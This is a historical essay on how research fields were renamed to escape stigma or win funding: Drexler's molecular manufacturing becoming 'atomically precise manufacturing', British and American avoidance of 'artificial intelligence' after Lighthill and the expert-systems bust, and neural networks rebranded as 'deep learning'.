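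That autumn, leaders of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, told Senator John McCain's staff that the section was a problem, according to the alliance's Nathan Tinker in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004). They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with fairly clear market prospects in the next fifteen years or so. Tinker had heard a figure of $5 million for the study and asked, "what more would we know afterwards?" He expected little more than a compilation of Drexler's writings and Foresight's conference papers.

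The law that President Bush signed in December called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", wording that the National Research Council's *Statement of Task* reproduces. In self-assembly, molecules come together without anyone positioning them, as water molecules do when ice forms. Manufacturers were already using the process. According to a Foresight Institute post, Harper and Holister compared the new study to one on the feasibility of sharpening a stick with a sharp knife. They at first assumed that somebody in Congress had confused self-assembly with assemblers.

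Lovy, writing in NanoBot, thought the change was deliberate. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which campaigned for the study, complained on Nanotechnology Now that the substituted term was "similar enough to fool people". Tinker's account partly supports Lovy, since the alliance did ask for the original study to be removed, but it does not establish who chose the replacement words. According to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, the alliance's head, Mark Modzelewski, gave a blunter reason than market prospects, saying that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

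The House bill also called for a second study, on safety, whose subjects included the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development." Congress dropped that item too, but kept self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into the environment as subjects. Reviewers still had to consider the dangers of Drexler's machines, although the law no longer named the technology that was supposed to produce them.

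The new name probably made this easier because it was specific. Nobody could have removed "nanotechnology" from a nanotechnology bill, but "molecular manufacturing" referred to one group's proposal, so a lobbyist could ask for its removal without endangering anyone else's funding.

### The verdict of 2006

The reviewers ended up studying molecular manufacturing anyway. Keiper (2005) reported in *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* that two government officials warned them at their first public workshop, in February 2005, not to stray into the more distant possibilities. Alan Goldstein, a committee member, replied that if they ignored molecular manufacturing "we can all go home!" In a session meant to establish a common language, John Randall of Zyvex, a Texas company that works on building things atom by atom, tried to define the main terms and concluded that experts would probably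 not agree on them.

The National Research Council's chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) kept the title Congress had given the study and presents the committee's findings on the subject. The committee quickly agreed that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If one join in a million fails, an object with a million joins comes out perfect about 37% of the time, but one with ten million joins does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. A product with a sextillion parts would need some other process, or a great deal of error correction.

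The committee then considered Drexler's proposal, which it mostly called by yet another name, "site-specific chemistry". It found that his calculations used accepted science but that hardly anyone had tested the key ideas in experiments. It said the speed, error rates and energy efficiency that such factories might reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee classed the work as "visionary engineering analysis" and compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to current studies of space elevators. The comparison is only partly favorable, because rockets did reach space but nobody has built a space elevator.

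The committee recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute called the result quite good by Washington's standards and asked for the initiative to start funding this work. Foresight also guessed that Peter Diamandis, a committee member who sat on its own board, had a large role in that part of the report.

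### Money for atomic precision

By then Foresight was using a fourth name, "atomically precise manufacturing". From 2005 to 2007 it worked with Battelle, a research organisation that manages several US national laboratories, on a plan for getting from existing methods to molecular factories. The first technical paper that the Foresight Institute (2007) published with the plan is "Atomically Precise Manufacturing Processes". Others cover protein engineering, DNA, ordinary synthetic chemistry and placing molecules with a microscope tip.

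"Atomically precise manufacturing" describes the result, a product in which every atom is where the designer specified. The term distinguishes exact structures from merely small ones without specifying a machine for making them, so researchers who thought Drexler's assemblers impossible could still work toward that result. Unlike "zettatechnology", it also covered early work on small structures, since a structure of a few dozen atoms can be atomically precise.

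This name did bring in public money. In October 2008 a consortium led by Zyvex Labs received $9.7 million from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and a Texas state fund (Nanowerk, *DARPA and technology fund award $9.7 million grant to atomically precise manufacturing*, 2008). The consortium planned to make atomically precise silicon structures one at a time, then move on to making products in volume. In 2010 Keiper complained that none of the initiative's research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Whether that is true depends on whether work like the consortium's counts as Drexler's kind.

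The Department of Energy then offered grants to small businesses for several years before its manufacturing office included the subject in a larger call for research proposals, according to InterNano, a nanomanufacturing website. In January 2018 the office announced up to $35 million for 24 projects. The department's *Emerging Research Exploration* (2018) lists five projects on atomically precise work, worth $7.9 million together.

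| Recipient | Federal share announced | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Zyvex Labs | $2,457,452 | Replace chosen hydrogen atoms on a surface with other atoms |
| University of Texas at Dallas | $2,417,938 | Make "molecular assembler microscope tips" 100 to 1,000 times faster |
| Dana-Farber Cancer Institute | $1,215,204 | Build billions of molecule-sized printers |
| University of California, Los Angeles | $1,000,000 | Make sharp tools that grab and position molecules |
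| Temple University | $795,834 | Design precise structures that speed up polyester production |

The laboratories may have received less than was announced. Owen's (2019) progress report on the Zyvex project, *Atomically-Precise Manufacturing for 2D-Designed Materials*, gives the department's share as $1.5 million and the partners' as $1.4 million. If all five projects ran for three years, as this one did, the announced total comes to $2.6 million a year. Federal agencies had reported about $1.1 billion for nanotechnology as early as 2005.

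Still, the wording had changed a great deal since 2003. The manufacturing office's plan, which Owen quotes, now included a programme for "automated, programmable, atomically precise manufacturing using positional assembly", very close to what Drexler had been asking for.

The experiments were more modest. Zyvex's method uses a fine metal tip to pull hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, leaving gaps where phosphorus atoms can attach. At the time, a phosphorus atom landed one or two atomic spacings from its target, and at best 70% of attempts succeeded. The team had automated patterning a ten-by-ten array of small patches, and expected its first customers to be quantum computing researchers.

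Part of this work had started elsewhere. A group at the University of Illinois developed the hydrogen technique in the 1990s, and Australian scientists used it to place single phosphorus atoms for a quantum computer project. Some of the research the Department of Energy funded as atomically precise manufacturing would probably have continued under another name.

### Doubts about the machines

Funders may have doubted Drexler's technical program itself, regardless of its name. The NanoBusiness Alliance's demand for a market within fifteen years would have excluded the program whether it was called molecular manufacturing or zettatechnology. The 2006 committee went beyond the wording of its instructions and considered the idea seriously, but still found little experimental evidence to judge it by.

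At the 2005 workshop, Phoenix had argued that molecular manufacturing deserved the same respect as quantum computing, since both were interesting theories with few practical results. An anonymous reader of Keiper's report objected that physicists had already run quantum algorithms in the laboratory, while nobody had demonstrated a single basic step of Drexler's chemistry with the molecular tools he described. Britain alone was putting more than £10 million into a quantum computing centre. If this reader was right, a speculative field could attract money when it had experiments to show, and Drexler's group had too few.

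Stigma probably explains the deleted study better than technical doubts do, though the doubts probably account for most of the missing research money. Somebody unsure whether a technology is possible has a reason to want a feasibility study, and the $5 million for this one was about 0.6% of what the agencies spent on nanotechnology in 2003. Modzelewski's remark about science fiction sounds more like stigma than doubt, and Diamandis used the word "stigma" at the workshop. The stigma was attached to Drexler's idea and followed it to each new name.

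"Atomically precise manufacturing" did better than the names before it, though it is hard to attribute that to the name itself. The money went to people who had working microscopes and potential customers. There was also a friendly official at the Department of Energy. David Forrest, who had joined the department's manufacturing office as a technology manager in 2012, was a longtime Foresight member, according to the Foresight Institute's *Funding announcements for Atomically Precise Manufacturing*.

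Most of the audience kept using the term "nanotechnology", and Foresight never fully dropped it. Foresight continued to hold conferences on nanotechnology and for a time called itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute.

### Who uses "atomically precise manufacturing" now

Large products with every atom in its intended place still do not exist in 2026. The phrase "atomically precise manufacturing" now seems to be used mainly by small companies that make tools for much smaller structures, and by people interested in Drexler's long-term goal. Zyvex Labs won renewed federal grants in 2021, including one to commercialise a faster microscope. Tiptek, a Pennsylvania company that makes microscope probes, has received $2.3 million from the Department of Energy, according to Inknowvation's *Novel Probes for Tip-Based Atomically Precise Manufacturing*. The department has also given it about $200,000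 to apply atomically precise manufacturing to qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

The Foresight Institute still uses "atomically precise manufacturing" interchangeably with "molecular manufacturing". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has examined the technology's possible risks, reserves the term for programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see. Zyvex's silicon devices do not meet that definition, although the Department of Energy paid for them as atomically precise manufacturing.

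## Avoiding the words "artificial intelligence" after the funding collapses

Unlike "nanotechnology", which Drexler lost control of because so many other people wanted to use it, "artificial intelligence" became a term that some researchers and companies stopped using. By the early 1980s in Britain, and a few years later in the United States, officials and customers associated it with broken promises.

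### A name chosen to escape another name

The American mathematician John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. It asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and it rested on the conjecture that people could describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. About twenty people attended the workshop, most of them briefly.

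Research on machines and minds was already called cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its famous leader was the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. McCarthy later wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape the association with cybernetics, because he did not want "to accept Norbert … Wiener as a guru" or to have to argue with him. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes this remark in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 lecture on the history of the name, and calls AI a brand. He does not mean this as an insult, since he thinks all disciplines are brands in a sense. Bender (2026) is more critical and calls the term marketing from the start, a wrapper for diverse problems that would appeal to a funder.

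Some of the guests at Dartmouth disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and, according to a history of the field quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, argued over several alternatives, including "cybernetics" and "automata studies". The conference proposal was broad, and Haigh notes, citing Ronald Kline's history of the conference, that it even listed "neuron nets", which the field later abandoned for decades.

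Unlike the names of most fields, "artificial intelligence" stated the goal, so a program that behaves stupidly makes the name embarrassing in a way that a failed experiment does not for "chemistry". The field's leaders also set deadlines. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had been at Dartmouth, predicted that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be able to do any job people did in organisations.

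### The Lighthill report

The first serious damage to the name came in Britain. In 1972 Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for his opinion of AI. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Lighthill was an authority on fluid dynamics and claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), relying on Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), adds that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about what his report should find.

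Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines for factories, and Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He saw respectable progress in both. Category B, which included building robots, was supposed to connect them, but he thought it had little to show and no good reason to exist. Most researchers, however, would have said that B *was* artificial intelligence. Lighthill's categories were an unusually destructive form of boundary work because they credited the field's successes to other disciplines and left the name "artificial intelligence" attached to its failures.

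Lighthill also argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones. Many AI programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised this difficulty from the beginning.

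Lighthill also speculated that men who built robots might be compensating for their inability to give birth. In a 1973 debate at the Royal Institution, McCarthy tried to defend AI's slow progress by pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence, part of Lighthill's own subject, for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) reprints McCarthy's recollection of the exchange and his regret that the BBC cut it from the broadcast.

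Donald Michie, who ran the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, lost his robot project, FREDDY, in February 1973, two months before the Council published the report. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), he recalls a "mass exodus" of trained researchers to posts abroad. He also says the Council had already endorsed a review in which its own computing committee marked machine intelligence for more support. Michie had good reason to resent Lighthill, but if he is right about that review, funding was set to increase until Lighthill intervened.

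The extent of the cuts is less certain. Menzies writes that the government ended support in nearly all British universities. A later note on a copy of the papers, *Lighthill 1973 Report*, says research continued but the academic establishment's loss of confidence lasted almost a decade.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the AI research community grew steadily through the 1970s, contrary to the many histories that extend this British collapse into a worldwide "first AI winter". Membership of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, nearly tripled from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The US defence research agency DARPA did cancel some work, including a speech recognition grant worth $3 million a year, but a field growing this quickly had little reason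 to rename itself.

### "Intelligent knowledge-based systems"

Public money returned to British AI because of Japan's Fifth Generation project, for which the Japanese government set aside $850 million in 1981. The project aimed to build computers that could converse, translate and reason. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, named after the British Telecom executive whose committee had proposed it. Its four main areas were software engineering, microchips, the "man-machine interface", and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS.

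*To every thing there is a season* (Georghiou, 2018) calls IKBS "a deliberately coined synonym for AI". Luke Georghiou, who spent seven years on the official evaluation of the programme, says that a group of leading AI academics chose the name to avoid the taint of Lighthill's review. They also wanted to avoid "expert systems", a looser label then in fashion, so they had some interest in precision too.

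Michie had given the same explanation in 1990, writing that the programme began "in scrupulous avoidance" of the term "artificial intelligence", but he blamed its officials and their academic advisers from *outside* AI. It is unclear from the dates who chose the name. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) traces the IKBS proposals to a research council subcommittee in May 1982, four months before the Alvey Committee made its own larger version. Both explanations are recollections, and Michie hedged his account of the motive with "it may be". Still, an aggrieved researcher and an official evaluator, writing 28 years apart, agree that the name was meant to distance the programme from Lighthill's verdict.

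The whole programme, covering all four areas, was worth £350 million, or about £940 million at 2018 prices, though that figure is often quoted as money for AI. Ostler (1990), in *The Alvey Programme*, gives £200 million over five years when comparing the programme with its successor, apparently counting only the government's part. Ostler had been an assistant director responsible for IKBS at the Department of Trade and Industry.

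Fear of Japan produced the programme, and Britain would probably have spent heavily on computing whatever anybody called AI. The new name may have influenced the smaller decision of whether to give AI researchers a share of the money. Officials who remembered Lighthill could approve "knowledge-based systems" without overruling him.

This protection did not extend to machine learning. According to Michie, a planning project could still qualify because operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics, offered a respectable justification for it, and logic programming could stand on its own. Machine learning was hard to justify without the discredited link between computing and the study of the mind. Michie worked on machine learning himself and naturally felt the omission, but it was a serious one for a programme meant to secure Britain's future in computing.

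The phrase confused businessmen. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), which advised companies on computing, told its members that no topic in the subject was "more confusing to management". Georghiou thinks IKBS may be one of the most obviously committee-designed terms ever coined. Peirce, who wanted to keep other people from borrowing his word, might have approved of such an unappealing name, but the Alvey researchers needed companies to use theirs.

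The disguise was also thin. In a parliamentary answer in January 1988, a defence minister still listed "intelligent knowledge-based systems" among Alvey's main areas (Hansard, 1988). But *Contemporary Cybernetics*, summarising the consultant Erik Arnold's evaluation of this part of the programme, reported a big success in reviving the fortunes of *artificial intelligence* in the UK. The old name was evidently safe to use again among people who followed the subject.

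Georghiou's verdict is more mixed. Alvey strengthened university research, but few British firms were willing or able to use the results. The programme also made some researchers buy British computers, and researchers on one project compared theirs to a Trabant when they could have had a Ferrari. The name IKBS may have helped researchers regain public funding, but by Ostler's figures that funding fell from about £40 million a year to less than £20 million after the programme ended. Alvey's director remembered IKBS as a ten-year plan, but Ostler found that the department had entirely forgotten this by the time he arrived in 1988.

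### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

In the United States, the trouble began with the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, such as "if the patient has this fever and this test result, suspect this infection". Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built several of the early ones. They interviewed specialists, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on test cases and asked the specialists about its mistakes.

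Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the boom that followed. The best-known system, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's order for a computer required. Its first release had only 480 rules, and its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold similar systems, along with expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred. DARPA began a large Strategic Computing programme in 1983, after Feigenbaum and others warned Congress and the public about Japan.

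During these good years, promoters of "expert systems" often offered the term as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". So American researchers and companies had a substitute name before their AI winter began, and the work done under that name caused the winter.

Drew McDermott of Yale anticipated this renaming at the field's main American conference in 1984. He described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, every start-up went bankrupt and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Then, he said, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

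Much of this happened within five years. Companies had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, but maintaining the systems also required specialists who were scarce. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. The systems could not learn, and they made absurd mistakes on unusual cases. Meanwhile ordinary workstations became good enough to run Lisp, and the market for specialised Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, disappeared in a single year, 1987, according to the 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter*.

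DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987. Jack Schwartz, who had taken over its computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. The agency turned to high-performance computing instead. Researchers could not get that funding simply by renaming their projects, because DARPA now wanted fast numerical calculation and most AI programs manipulated symbols. Schwartz objected to the technology, and presumably would have done so whatever it was called.

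Relabelling was easier in business. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that software companies resold the basic idea of an expert system as "business logic" during the 1990s. A bank that wanted its computers to refuse certain loans still needed someone to write the conditions as rules, and "business rules management" became another name for much the same thing. Rule-based programs also became central to network security. The new names hid the old one, but they also described what the software was for without calling it intelligent.

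### Conferences, books and prizes

Haigh's figures for conferences and books, and Menzies's for meetings of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), give some idea of how long the slump lasted.

| Measure | Peak | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Combined attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | Sharp fall to a low around 1999; full recovery in the early 2010s |
| Attendance at AAAI's own conference | Mid-1980s | Far below the peak, but stable from 1995 to 2002 |
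| "Artificial intelligence" in English-language books | 1980s | Less than a third of the peak rate by 2010, and still falling |
| "Expert systems" in English-language books | Late 1980s, when it was as common as "artificial intelligence" | Fell faster than "artificial intelligence" |

The field also lost credibility among other computer scientists. AI researchers had won four of the first ten Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, but they won none between 1995 and 2010.

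Attendance is a poor measure of how many researchers stayed in the field. Haigh writes that by 1984 the AAAI conference was starting to feel like a trade show, so part of the later fall was salesmen and their customers no longer coming. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because two general conferences had dominated AI in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s the same community was attending about a dozen, many of them on a specialty such as robots or computer vision.

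Conference attendance rose after 1999, but the term "artificial intelligence" was still becoming rarer in books in 2010. If the term had declined only because there was less research, its use should have recovered as researchers returned to the conferences. Perhaps much of their work was appearing under other names. But books also reflect the general public's interests, and may lag behind a revival in research by many years.

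Counts of research grants or paper titles would be much better evidence, particularly if they covered the same researchers from before 1987 until well into the 1990s. Such counts would make it easy to spot researchers who kept working on the same problem but stopped calling it AI. Nobody seems to have published one.

### Did researchers hide behind other names?

Accounts of the funding collapses often say that researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" afterwards. The 2014 Wikipedia article says that many AI researchers "deliberately call their work by other names", including informatics, machine learning, intelligent agents and computational intelligence. It says some of them may really think their field is different, but that the new names also help to win funding.

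The article cites John Markoff's 2005 reporting in the *New York Times* for its point about funding, but the sentence it quotes is more cautious. Markoff wrote that at the field's low point *some* computer scientists and software engineers avoided the term "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". He was describing embarrassment, and he did not say how many people felt it or whether avoiding the term brought them any money.

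Other testimony comes mostly from business. *AI By Any Other Name* (*Dr. Dobb's Journal*, 2005), written for programmers, recalled that after the crash "the best way to kill a product" was to give it an AI name. In 2006 a Pittsburgh business newspaper reported that some people thought the word "robotics" hurt a company's chances of funding. In 2007 *The Economist* quoted Alex Castro on investors who were put off by the term "voice recognition", which, like "artificial intelligence", they associated with systems that had not done what was promised. The last two reports are good evidence of stigma, but they weaken the case for renaming, since "robotics" and "voice recognition" were among the names a company might have changed to.

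In universities, by contrast, Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers for other parts of computer science. In 1991 the ACM and another professional society made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computing student should cover. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* when they published it in 1995, near the bottom of the slump, and it quickly became the standard one. Menzies claimed in 2003 that graduate students who wanted the hardest problems were "always proud to boast that they are working on AI", though he was introducing a special issue meant to celebrate the field.

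Haigh's evidence is compatible with a good deal of quiet renaming. A professor with a permanent post can keep teaching a course called "Artificial Intelligence" while describing a grant proposal as something else. Haigh himself says that AI grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers most. They had the strongest reasons to choose a safer word, and a list of courses would not show their choices.

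A name can also disappear for innocent reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that once a piece of AI becomes useful and common enough, people stop calling it AI. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) similarly described surprisingly useful and widespread technologies from a field reputed to have achieved very little. In 1999 Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, warned that neighbouring disciplines might break up the field by joining with it to build practical applications. An engineer who uses a planning program to schedule deliveries may call the work logistics because the customers are in logistics.

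Some of the supposed euphemisms were never substitutes for "artificial intelligence". IBM's speech recognition group began its statistical work in the 1970s, long before the American winter, and did not consider it AI, although DARPA classed its own speech programme as AI that decade. Many people in machine learning also belonged to a separate community with its own history.

The common claim that people avoided the words "artificial intelligence" after funding collapsed is well supported for British officials and their advisers in 1982 and for companies that sold software after 1987. The evidence for American academics is thin, so it is safer to say that some of them avoided the term than that many did.

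### Shelter from a reputation

Unlike Drexler, a British AI researcher in 1982 had little to gain from a more precise name, because the officials who distributed funding already knew what AI was and thought Lighthill had discredited it. A vaguer name was more useful, as long as it sounded new and did not commit researchers to building a thinking machine.

By 1981, British AI researchers had very little funding left to lose. American AI companies were in a similar position in 1990, because the AI label had stopped attracting investors and was driving customers away. Both groups could try another name with very little risk. University departments had more to lose, including established courses and, later, a famous textbook, and they mostly kept the old name.

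A replacement name protects a field only until the work done under that name also disappoints. "Expert systems" began as a less controversial term than "artificial intelligence", but fell out of use faster when the products failed. "Business logic" fared better, perhaps because expectations for it were low.

Other groups took up the name "nanotechnology", but in the 1990s hardly anybody outside AI wanted to describe their work as "artificial intelligence", a name some AI researchers had themselves stopped using. Textbooks and conference programmes kept the name, and anyone with results could still present them under it.

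## Machine learning, deep learning and AGI, and the return of the name AI

The results that restored the reputation of "artificial intelligence" came largely from people who called their work something else. By 2010, specialists in machine learning and neural networks had their own conferences and little to do with the AI societies. Some had renamed their work to escape ridicule, but others worked in a tradition as old as AI.

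### A separate community from the start

In 1955, the year McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence", Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described how a machine might tell a printed A from a printed O. They put images of both letters through sequences of simple operations and looked for sequences whose results separated the As from the Os, without trying to define either letter. Selfridge called this "pattern recognition".

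Mendon-Plasek (2020) argues in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* that a community distinct from AI grew up around pattern recognition. Its members had often trained as electrical engineers. Their funding tended to come through company laboratories, such as those of Bell and IBM, and to be tied to a particular military problem, whereas the US defence research agency funded AI groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon with few conditions. Pattern recognition also brought little prestige, and Selfridge and Dinneen worked on it informally during lunch hours.

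The community also slowly developed its own standards. John Munson's group at the Stanford Research Institute trained a program on the handwriting of twelve people, and it correctly read 80% of the characters written by four others. Nobody could say whether the program was better than one with a lower score on messier handwriting. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, had proposed judging machines by the cost of their mistakes as well as the number. For example, a machine might misread 1% of fours as nines, at a cost of 10 each, and 5% as asterisks, at a cost of 1 each because a clerk will notice them. Its expected cost per four is 0.01 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15. A rival that misreads 2% of fours as nines and makes no other mistakes has a third as many errors but a higher expected cost, 0.20.

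Chow's measure did not solve the problem of different data sets, and many engineers ignored this kind of theory until the early 1970s. But "learning" gradually came to mean adjusting a machine to reduce a measure of loss like Chow's, and it still means roughly that in machine learning.

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist and leading neural network researcher, gave Tom Mitchell a less flattering account of these names in *Machine Learning*, a 2026 podcast on the field's history. When the perceptron, a 1950s learning machine that loosely imitated nerve cells, fell out of favour in the late 1960s, LeCun said, its researchers kept doing the same work and "just changed the name". One branch became "adaptive filters", which modems later relied on. The other became "statistical pattern recognition", which he thinks sounded much more serious.

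Perceptron researchers cannot have invented the term "pattern recognition" as a disguise, because Selfridge was using it fourteen years before the book that discredited the perceptron. The field's first workshop under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, in 1966, also came before the book. LeCun may well be right about some of these researchers, but he was a child at the time and learned this history from old papers.

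Pattern recognition and AI were not completely separate, however. According to the pattern recognition website 37steps, early meetings attracted people from both fields, and many were comfortable with either description. Selfridge presented his work in the same 1955 session as Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, who talked about chess. Mendon-Plasek's distinction therefore applies better to training, funding and choice of problems than to individual researchers. By his account, AI adopted pattern recognition's methods in the 1980s, so much of what later looked like AI under another name had originally come from outside AI.

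### Neural networks lose their name twice

The description "renamed AI" fits neural networks better, since the Dartmouth proposal had listed them. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by adjustable connections, and the perceptron had a single layer of these connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed how few patterns one layer could recognise. Haigh found that by the 1980s AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks.

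In the early 1980s, LeCun looked for living researchers and found a small American group working almost in secret. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), they kept words like "neural" and "learning" out of their papers to avoid rejection by reviewers. Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* reports that LeCun also remembers a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, the British-born researcher at the centre of the group, written in coded language to get around the taboo. Both stories seem to come from LeCun, so they are not independent evidence.

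The old name "neural networks" became respectable again in 1986, when Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with several layers. The method, backpropagation, measures the error in a network's output and works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to it. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NIPS, began the next year, with the supposedly embarrassing word "neural" in its title. It eventually grew much larger than the main American AI conference. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere because the AI societies preferred symbols and logic.

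In the late 1990s machine learning researchers turned from neural networks to methods that were easier to analyse mathematically, especially support vector machines, which one of Yann LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs had helped to invent. LeCun says that neural networks became a "topic of mockery", although his own were reading cheques for banks. He worked on image compression instead for about five years. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had to pressure his students to work on neural networks. They were "afraid of seeing their paper rejected", he recalled in KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), and he added that this happened quite a bit.

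This second stigma had little to do with the AI winter. The people rejecting the papers worked in machine learning themselves, so calling the work "machine learning" would not have changed their minds.

### Choosing "deep learning"

In *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun says that he, Hinton and Bengio began a "conspiracy" around 2003 to revive interest in neural networks that learn their own representations. At the time, engineers usually decided which features of an image a program should look for, such as edges or corners. The three wanted the network to find useful features itself, with each layer building on the one before.

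LeCun and his colleagues called this "deep learning". He told Mitchell that they "rebranded" because people were again mocking neural nets, and broadening the scope a little seemed like a good idea. He says none of them remembers who came up with the phrase.

The word "deep" refers only to the number of layers, but it was a good choice for arguing against rival methods such as support vector machines. LeCun regarded these, for all their beautiful mathematics, as "simple two-layer systems". Calling the field deep learning instead of neural networks removed a doubtful comparison with the brain that critics could object to, and left them defending methods that sounded shallow. LeCun himself was wary of the comparison. An interviewer quoted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* noticed that he spoke of "convolutional nets", the type of network he had developed for images, and left out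 the word "neural". Earlier in the interview, LeCun had said that describing the technique as working like the brain leads to hype, and that AI had gone through its winters because people claimed things they could not deliver.

Much of deep learning was older neural network research under a new name. In 2014 LeCun defined deep learning as any method that can train a system with more than two or three hidden layers (those between the input and the output). His 1990s cheque reader had five layers in all, so it probably qualified. He also told Piatetsky that many recent applications were "not very different from the neural nets of the late 80's", apart from faster chips, far more data and a few new tricks.

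In 2007 the three proposed an official workshop on deep learning at NIPS, and the organisers refused. They held a "pirate" workshop instead, with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), and hundreds of people came. LeCun dates the community's rebirth from that meeting. Enough people were now interested that a paper sent to a machine learning conference might reach a reviewer who knew the subject, and conferences began to accept more deep learning papers.

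The new name may have helped to gather that crowd, but it did not bring in the first money. CIFAR was already supporting Hinton's programme on neural computation and perception, so at least one funder did not mind the word "neural". There was also something new to hear about in 2007. Hinton and others had recently found a way to prepare each layer of a network before training the whole, which they thought would make deep networks practical. (They later found they could do without it.)

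The name had very little effect outside machine learning. In late 2011 LeCun's group sent the leading computer vision conference a paper on a network that labelled every pixel in a picture with the kind of object it belonged to. The network equalled or beat the best existing results and was fifty times faster than its nearest competitor. All three reviewers were strongly negative. LeCun says most people in the field did not know what a convolutional net was, and one objection was that there was no reason to learn features that could be designed by hand. He wrote an angry letter calling the reviewers "clueless", and a machine learning conference accepted the paper.

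ImageNet, a contest in identifying objects in photographs, changed their minds. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a deep network whose five guesses included the right object about 85% of the time, MIT Technology Review reports. That was more than ten percentage points better than the runner-up. By 2014, LeCun claims, nobody could get a paper into the same vision conference without using neural networks. Even if he is exaggerating, researchers changed their minds quickly, and the phrase "deep learning" had already been in use for at least five years.

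### An invitation few accepted

The separate conferences made it harder for AI meetings to recruit machine learning specialists. When Michael Wooldridge, a British AI researcher, was chairing the main European AI conference, he found that few were interested in joining its programme committee, which chooses the papers. Haigh dates this to 2011, but dblp's *19th ECAI 2010* (2010), a computer science bibliography entry, lists Wooldridge as an editor of the proceedings of the August 2010 meeting in Lisbon. If he was recruiting for that meeting, he must have done so by early 2010.

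One organiser's disappointment is limited evidence, and the specialists may not have been ashamed of AI. Reviewing is unpaid, and they already had a bigger conference of their own to review for. But their absence would have left an AI conference with few people able to judge machine learning papers, which would have given their colleagues less reason to submit any. LeCun reacted to the vision reviewers in the same way, telling the organisers that he would advise his students not to submit there. Hardly anyone at the AI conferences would have been well placed to foresee the deep learning breakthrough of 2012.

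### Companies bring back "AI"

Companies with results to show were the first to readopt the name. IBM had already presented Watson, the computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as artificial intelligence. In mid-2013 Facebook wanted to expand in a subject that, LeCun told Mitchell, was "not yet called AI", at least not by everyone. That December it hired LeCun to run a new laboratory named Facebook AI Research. Google, which had bought the small company founded by Hinton and his two students, renamed its research division Google AI in 2018.

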